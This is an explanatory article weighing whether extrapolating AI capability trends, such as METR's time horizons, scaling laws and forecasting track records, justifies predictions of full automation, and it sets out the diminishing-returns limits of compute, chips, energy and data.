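# Arguments that extrapolating AI progress to full automation overshoots

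## What is being extrapolated, and what full automation means

Many forecasts of AI's effect on work rest on extrapolation, which means assuming that a measured trend in what AI systems can do will continue in the same mathematical form. A widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR plots the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled human needs, against the models' release dates. With length on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, is at two seconds, and o3, from spring 2025, is at 110 minutes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, extended the line and found that it reaches tasks of a full working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

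People disagree about what would follow if an AI could complete month-long software projects. It might replace programmers, speed up AI research so much that the automation of everything else follows, or be a very good tool for well-defined tasks while people still do the rest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from test scores with what OpenAI and Google had reported about AI in their own research work. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the extrapolated figures at 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Much of the disagreement depends on what the trend line measures and which kind of automation each side has in mind.

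### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues at METR started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56. Near the top of the range, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, made timed attempts at most of the tasks. The researchers defined a task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person would not dominate the figure. When they had no usable human time, they estimated one.

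METR then gives the AI model the same tasks, with tools for running code, and makes several attempts at each. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. The last step fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and METR fits *h* and β separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Together with *h*, it determines the horizon at any other success rate. For example, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

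Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86, a fairly gentle slope. A model with that slope succeeds on about 65% of tasks half as long as its horizon, 35% of tasks twice as long, and 12% of tasks ten times as long. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

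A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours; AI agents usually finish them several times faster. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The human times come from people new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI's results fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. So a two-hour horizon is closer to two hours of work by a capable freelancer on their first day than by an experienced employee.

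The time a task takes also measures only one kind of difficulty. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same few minutes for people who can do each. Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, replied that METR was partly aiming to factor out expertise. He said models could already answer olympiad questions that very few people can, but still failed at errands, and METR wanted to measure something closer to the number of steps a system can string together. Rein said METR chose software because its main worries about dangerous AI depend on it, developers concentrate on it, and a program can check the answers. The last two are also reasons why results on software might overstate AI's ability at other work.

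### The Epoch Capabilities Index and effective compute

These forecasts also use two other quantities. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines from 41 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). It is used to compare models over periods long enough for any one benchmark to stop distinguishing between them. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, and estimates all three together. The ECI is *C*, on a scale that Epoch AI sets by convention so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A ten-point gain therefore has to be converted to mean anything in hours of work, and the extrapolated horizons that Naam attacked depend on such a conversion.

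Effective compute measures what goes into training a model, not how capable the model is. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. If a developer uses four times as much compute, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, effective compute grows twelvefold. The efficiency gain is hard to estimate, and the article's best guess is tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

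METR's trend line plots an output, the time horizon, against calendar time rather than against the inputs that produce it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the horizon as a function of effective compute. On that view, the line has been straight because compute and algorithms grew steadily, and a slowdown in spending on compute would bend it even if each unit of effective compute still contributed as much as before.

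### The doubling arithmetic

Exponential growth means a constant doubling time, so extrapolating it takes one line:

months needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The usual target is 167 hours, or one month of human working time (about 2,000 hours a year divided by twelve). Kwa and colleagues chose it partly because a new employee starts to be useful after roughly a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as a new hire does.

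In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Reaching 167 hours would take a 33-fold increase, or just over five doublings. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, over 2019–2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revision with more long tasks, gives 131 days, a little over four months, for models released since 2023.

| Target, from a 5-hour horizon | Doublings | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
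|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 3.0 | 21 months | 12 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.1 | 35 months | 20 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | 61 months | 35 months |

Extrapolating from January 2026, models would reach month-long tasks around December 2028 on the slower trend and September 2027 on the faster one. Progress has so far been faster than both trends. Cotra (2026) used this reasoning in January to forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March called that much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the newest models had reached about a human work week by November.

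The projected date depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) works this through for the model o1, using a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days. A one-month horizon is then eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, it would take one more doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years.

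This is why uncertainty about any single model affects the extrapolation less than one might expect. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or between five and eight months of progress.

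The formula assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which is doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

### Four meanings of full automation

"Full automation" means that AI does all the tasks in some field without human labour. Its meaning therefore depends on the field, and people often switch from one field to another within an argument.

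In the narrowest sense, full automation means that a person can hand a single task to AI and use the result without redoing the work. Time horizons are directly relevant to this sense, as long as they come with a success rate.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, many of which nobody would think to write down. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, the humans in its tests lacked the context of an experienced employee. Second, the tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Third, most jobs involve other people and have measures of success that a program can't score.

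Automating AI research is a special case because its product is better AI, and it too can mean several things. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines an "automated coder" as the full automation of coding, and clearly distinguishes it from superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Coding is a large part of AI research, but the research also includes other work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* considers the point at which AIs fully automate research and development within one AI company, which could happen while nearly every other employer still depended on people.

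In its widest sense, full automation covers the whole economy, including care work, construction and repair as well as desk work. Some forecasters consider only remote work, meaning jobs a person can do entirely through a computer, and so leave out robotics.

No point on METR's line corresponds to the wider senses of full automation. Kwa and colleagues observe that an AI able to do every task that human experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate. An exponential trend gives a finite horizon at every date, so there are always longer tasks on which the AI mostly fails. Extrapolating from the line to full automation, even of software alone, therefore requires assuming either that growth at some point becomes faster than exponential or that some finite horizon is enough. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, suggests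 the latter: if people can split even very complex problems in a field into pieces that take a year or less, an AI with a year-long horizon might be able to solve anything a human can in that field. This is plausible for large software projects, but less obviously true of work where the hard part is deciding what the pieces are.

### From a test score to an economy

The full argument for near-total automation starts from the assumption that test scores will keep rising as they have. Four inferences follow: an AI that passes the tests can do real tasks of similar length, one that does the tasks can do the whole job, firms will reorganise around it, and enough firms in enough industries will do so to automate the economy. The argument can fail at any of these steps, and most objections target a specific one.

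The argument from diminishing returns disputes that scores will keep rising at the same pace. If each equal gain requires more computing power, data or research than the last, growth slows when budgets stop growing. Objections about measurement, such as Naam's, concern the step from tests to real tasks. METR's original tasks are all automatically scored, involve no other people or AI agents, and seldom penalize a single mistake, while much paid work is the opposite in all three respects.

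Bottleneck tasks matter in the step from tasks to jobs. These are tasks that AI cannot yet do and that limit the output of a process whose other tasks are automated. If AI instantly does nine-tenths of a job and a person must still do the last tenth, output per person can rise tenfold, but the job still needs a person. The next obstacle is the deployment gap, the difference between what a model does in tests and what organisations get done with it. A firm may need to rearrange its records, procedures and legal responsibilities before it gains much from a model that could already do the work. The same reasoning about bottlenecks also applies between industries.

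Automating AI research complicates this picture because it can feed back into the beginning of the chain. Forethought's *Will AI R and D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues that soon after AI systems can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If progress then sped up sharply, AI would be much stronger at the later links than today's trend implies. Someone who believes this needs the chain to hold only until AI research is automated at a handful of companies.

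Critics of extrapolation claim either that the trend will bend or that it will hold without leading to full automation. A bend by itself only delays progress. If the next doubling takes seven months and each one after that takes a fifth longer than the one before, five doublings take 52 months instead of 35, but AI still reaches month-long tasks. To rule that out, a critic has to argue for a ceiling below 167 hours. Someone can also expect a bend and still have short timelines. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the recent fast pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, but gives a median of three years to artificial general intelligence.

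The other claim holds even if the trend continues unchanged. An AI with a 50% horizon of one month fails half of month-long tasks. If its 80% horizon is one-fifth as long, as in METR's earlier measurements, it is about 33 working hours, and extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives roughly 50 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, so the last figure is only what the curve implies. On that figure, an employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100 would still want someone to check any task longer than an hour.

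## The case for trusting the trend

The first argument for extrapolation is that the trend has already held over a wide range. Time horizons grew about 72,000-fold, or 16 doublings, from GPT-2's two seconds to the week-long tasks that the newest models could do by November 2026. Going from a week to a working month would take only two more doublings, and reaching a working year would take fewer than six. The growth also continued through large changes in how developers build AI. GPT-2 could do little more than continue a piece of text, while current models reason at length, run programs and work through a job in many steps. People who trust the trend add that the methods behind it still work, and that forecasters who expected less have mostly been wrong.

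### The drivers of progress

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about when AI might match human abilities, argued that four drivers of AI progress would all keep working through 2028. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. The second is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The third is using more computation when the model is in use, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. The fourth is better agent software, which gives a model tools and keeps it going through a long task. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found in October that all four were still working.

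Because AI progress has several drivers, it can continue when one stalls, and this may already have happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5 a year earlier. They are very unsure, since companies disclose little about their training. But between spring 2025 and February 2026, the longest measured horizon rose from under two hours to about twelve. If the estimate is right, that growth didn't depend on ever larger single runs. The other drivers contributed more of it, and nobody knows how long they can keep doing so.

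### Forecasters who expected less

An early test came from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* was published, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Three of these were about AI benchmark scores, and one was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four AI questions a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

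These people overestimated machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air by a factor of at least 30, so they weren't simply cautious about new technology. Individual participants also failed to beat an algorithm that answered every question by extending the current trend, and even the median of the whole group did not clearly beat it. This is good evidence for extrapolating in general, but weaker evidence for extrapolating AI progress, because many of the 38 questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that never happened.

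The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

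The same panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, also forecast time horizons in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). When the survey opened on April 20, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

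Panellists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes 2.4 doublings, which would be complete by autumn 2027 even at the older pace of seven months each. So the median expert was forecasting a considerable slowdown while the measurements showed that progress was speeding up.

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has scored his own forecasts. Three of five outcomes fell within the ranges he gave, and his other two forecasts were far too low. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

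He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed scores would rise by equal amounts. On the curve that benchmark scores usually follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees the first rise and then expects a score of 10% to reach only 12% will be badly wrong.

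Cotra made a milder version of the first mistake. In January she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20, but she went higher in case the recent pace continued. Weeks later METR measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The previous record was five hours, held by a model released only two and a half months before Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for the new measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was compatible with almost no progress or with nearly four doublings. Cotra relied more on the individual tasks. The model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people over eight hours. In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. In November it was about a working week, which was at the top of her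 January range but well short of 100 hours.

According to Todd, leaders of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18. The delay was short, but at the upper end events took three times as long as predicted. At that ratio, full automation predicted in five years would arrive a decade late.

### Forecasters who got 2025 about right

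"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is too strong. In an AI Digest survey, 421 people, most of them fairly junior AI professionals with short timelines, forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The table gives the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
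| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

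On FrontierMath, this group predicted a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd, writing over six months later, predicted for the end of 2026. The survey's timing gave them some help. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) explains that the survey was open from late November 2024 to January 20, 2025, and that during this period OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the top FrontierMath score to 24%. Even so, people who expected fast progress mostly predicted the benchmarks well. They were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, partly because they thought developers would train specifically for it, and their revenue forecasts were much too low.

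### AI 2027 and its grading

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast to have predicted faster AI progress than has occurred. Lifland, Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. It covers 2025 through 2027 and gives figures for many stages. In the scenario, AI agents become useful at coding, take it over completely, and then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027.

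Lifland and Kokotajlo graded each prediction for 2025 by pace, where 1 means reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then revised it to about 75% in July 2026 with more data. The method of averaging changes the result about as much as the revision did. In February, averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions, which they consider a worse guide, had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

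The results for separate measures varied a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified the scenario had a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the path that the team had intended, and at 0.66 times the pace of the one it originally published, which contained an error.
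- Uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was behind. The main reason is that Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of what it had been in early 2025. Their figure for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same arithmetic gives August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, however, and with that adjustment they moved the 65% version to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. (By the summer their own timelines had become slightly shorter, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).)

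Progress at three-quarters of the pace of *AI 2027* is still very fast, and Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The team wrote down the path it thought most likely, not a median forecast. The most likely path can place an event considerably earlier than the date by which it has an even chance of having happened.

### Why plain trends undershoot and faster curves overshoot

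An exponential forecast comes in too low whenever growth speeds up. Starting from January 2026, a seven-month doubling time would have predicted about 13 hours by November, and a four-month doubling time about 28 hours. The newest models were at about 40 hours by then. Averaging the two trends would have given a forecast that was too low by a factor of about two.

The obvious remedy is to assume that each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the next one takes four months and every later one takes 10% less than the one before. The total time for all future doublings is then

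4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

After 40 months the horizon is infinite, so a curve of this kind, unlike a plain exponential, reaches full automation, at least of the tasks used to measure the horizon. But the date depends on how much shorter each doubling is than the one before, which is extremely hard to estimate. If each doubling takes 5% less time instead of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 80 months. The first three doublings would then take 11.4 months instead of 10.8, a difference of under three weeks, and no current measurement of time horizons is nearly precise enough to detect it. A forecast that is right about the first year could therefore miss the date of full automation by more than three years.

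In the grades for *AI 2027*, the time horizon roughly kept to its intended path, but this only weakly supports the later, steeper part of the curve, because milder curves would have fitted 2025 about as well. The steeper part depends on AI speeding up AI research, and uplift is one of the measures that fell behind.

### Forecasting what AI cannot do yet

A trend line needs a starting point, so it can only cover tasks that AI already does at least a little. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for those tasks but a bad one for tasks that AI cannot do at all. An influential 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne on which jobs computers could take over assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could write down rules for it. Later that decade, others described AI as a technology for making predictions,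 because that was what the systems of the day did well. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the researcher Andrew Ng, left out programming, mathematics and answering questions. Erdil finds the same fault in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu based it on the fraction of tasks worth automating among those that existing language models could help with. Erdil thinks the figure is reasonable for a slightly better version of today's models, but that is not what he expects to exist in ten years.

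For tasks with no trend, Erdil starts from the human brain, which can do them with about 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 10²⁴ operations of learning by the age of 30, and the data a person meets in that time. Developers can already match all of this for most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil puts an upper limit on the computation needed to find one by estimating how much evolution could have used, 10⁴⁵ operations. Developers had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰. If the amount needed is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude in between, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the search covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders, which gives up to a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this because the model may be wrong, then adds that the true figure should be significantly above 10%, since developers can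 make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The weak point is the assumption that all orders of magnitude are equally likely, for which there is little evidence either way. Forecasts from first principles also fail when one input is wrong. Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast that compared AI training with the brain, was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But as Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out, it assumed algorithms would become 30% more efficient per year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, growth of 30% per year multiplies efficiency by less than four, while growth of 200% multiplies it by 243.

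Erdil presents his argument as a reason to expect more from AI than extrapolators do. But it also weakens the case for using a trend line to predict full automation, which by definition includes the tasks AI can't do yet. If progress on familiar tasks is a poor guide to progress on those, even a long, steady trend on familiar tasks doesn't show when AI will be able to do the rest.

Even for one familiar task, extrapolating the trend can mislead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports contests between professional forecasters and teams of AI forecasting bots. The bots were 8.9 points behind in late 2024, 17.7 in early 2025 and 20 in the following quarter. Extending that trend would have predicted a still wider gap, but the gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, the last too small to distinguish from a tie.

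### From eighteen months to full automation

The record is strong evidence against anyone who said in 2024 or 2025 that AI was about to stop improving. It is much weaker evidence against critics who accept that test scores will rise but doubt that tests measure what employers need. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected this later. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Erdil differ by decades on timelines largely because they disagree about what benchmarks mean. A result that both sides expect cannot settle that kind of dispute. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had no significant correlation with participants' beliefs about long-run risks.

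The misses are also related to one another. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the time horizon and company revenue all beat expectations in the same period, and Todd traces much of his own error to whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, which it did. The misses are therefore closer to one surprise that showed up in many places than to a dozen separate failures by the sceptics.

How accurate AI forecasts look depends heavily on what is scored. Open Philanthropy analyzed forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus and found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, including computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews an earlier survey in which 352 AI researchers dated 32 milestones, and concludes that they were "just right" on the whole. AI Forecast Ledger's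 *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows only the most prominent public predictions, and one of the five settled by September had come true. The failures include the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Todd's list is strong on benchmarks and revenue. He agrees with most forecasters that large effects on employment and economic output, the measures closest to full automation, were not due yet, and none have appeared.

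Cotra's August follow-up, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), covers a wider range of work. In January she had chosen an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of completing each easier task within the year and a 20% chance for each harder one. If those odds were right, AI should complete about five of the ten by December. By mid-August it had completed roughly four, counting a maths result that met her prediction in spirit, and she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. AI had finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad. It was unclear whether AI could organise a birthday party for 20 children, and a wedding for 100 guests was far beyond its abilities, which she attributed to weak reliability and judgement. She did not automatically raise her odds of more extreme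 outcomes, partly because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

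## The argument from diminishing returns

AI has long progressed steadily, but developers have used exponentially growing amounts of computing power, money, electricity and data to sustain that progress. The argument from diminishing returns holds that each further gain takes more input than the last, and that the extra input will run short. The evidence on the first claim comes mainly from scaling laws.

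### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. Researchers usually measure the error as "loss". A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. No model can get there, because nobody can know for certain how a stranger's sentence will end. Researchers therefore split the loss into two parts:

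loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^−*α*

*E* is the irreducible error, which no amount of training removes. The second term is the reducible error, which falls as a power of *C*, the computation used in training. The exponent *α* sets how fast it falls, and *A* is a constant.

To halve the reducible error, a developer has to multiply compute *C* by a factor *k* for which *k*^−*α* = 1/2, so *k* = 2^(1/*α*). In an early estimate, published in 2020, researchers at OpenAI put the exponent *α* at about 0.05. At that value, *k* is 2²⁰, so each halving of the error multiplies the compute required by about a million.

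Later estimates are lower. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use the 2022 Chinchilla scaling law to find that halving the error takes about 90 times the compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 in their own experiments, which implies a factor of about 1,700. The exponent varies with the training data and with how a developer splits text into tokens, so none of these figures is universal.

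| Exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible error | Time if compute grows 5× a year | Time if it grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (2020 estimate) | 1,000,000× | 8.6 years | 20 years |
| 0.093 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1,700× | 4.6 years | 10.8 years |
| 0.154 (Chinchilla) | 90× | 2.8 years | 6.5 years |

These times assume that algorithms don't improve. Even in the most favourable row, a developer needs 90 times the compute to halve the error once and 8,100 times to halve it twice, although the second halving removes only half as much error as the first. In that sense, diminishing returns are part of the law. People who trust the trend don't dispute this, but they have expected the inputs to keep multiplying.

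### Whether the inputs can keep growing

In November 2026, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, endorsed much of the claim about supply. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* that the panel credits scaling, meaning the use of ever more compute and data, with the chief advances of the past five years. The panel also finds that scaling is running into limits on both, which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and more computation when a model is in use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel expects the next phase to rely also on smarter algorithms and smaller models.

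That headline overstates the panel's finding. The panel says that one way of making progress is getting harder, but also that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. A shift to reasoning doesn't end the need for compute, because a model uses more of it when it reasons for longer.

**Compute and chips.** Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since then. If the largest training run kept growing fivefold a year while chip supply grew 2.5-fold, the run's share of the supply would double every year. A share of 1% would reach 100% in under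 seven years, leaving no new computing power for serving customers. The supply is also fragile because almost all of it comes through a single chip foundry in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, so developers have also had to spend more, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost $43 billion in three years and $525 billion in five. Stanford HAI reports that Google's entire capital spending in 2025 was a little over $150 billion.

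Whether investors will pay depends on revenue. The AI100 panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way". A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* reconstructs OpenAI's answer as the claim that the value of better models rises exponentially along with their cost, so the investment remains worthwhile. Fogelson and colleagues agree that revenue is the deciding factor, and note that it has so far grown fast enough to justify the spending. That is a reason to expect a few more years of growth, but the growth can't continue indefinitely, because a cost that rises 3.5-fold a year soon exceeds any company's revenue, and eventually the size of the economy.

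Stanford's 2025 AI Index found that the power needed to train notable models doubles about once a year, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). The largest data centres are now approaching one gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes. Ten more doublings would take a single site to about 1,000 gigawatts, roughly twice the average electricity use of the whole United States, so this trend can't last another decade. It can last a few more years, though, as Epoch AI finds that developers can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years and that the main trends appear set to continue through 2030. Local opposition may be a more immediate obstacle than engineering. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

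Under the Chinchilla law, a developer with more compute should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a hundredfold increase calls for ten times as much text. The amount people write doesn't grow tenfold every few years. The Living Library, an online collection of writing on governance, mentions projections that suitable text will run out between 2026 and 2032. Developers can train on text that models generate, but Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, a commentary on the AI Index, says it can't yet fully replace real text in pretraining. Mixing real and generated text can speed up training, but the resulting models are no better than ones trained on high-quality real text.

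The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers may get past this limit fairly smoothly by training models on the models' own attempts at tasks, in simulation and in the real world. Reinforcement learning already works this way, but it suits programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result, much better than work that only an experienced person can judge.

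Developers can scale up a new method such as reinforcement learning very fast while it uses a small share of their training compute. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of a developer's training compute, using ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. If it accounts for half, using ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 based on this reasoning.

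The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, and outsiders can't tell whether reinforcement learning still has room to grow or whether something else is now driving progress. The reasoning behind the prediction is still sound, but it doesn't establish when a slowdown would begin.

### The cost of running an agent

AI agents cost money to run as well as to train. If an agent costs more to run than a person costs to hire, few employers will use it, however capable it is. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether time horizons had grown partly because developers were spending more on each task. Since GPT-2, models have become about 4,000 times larger and generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task.

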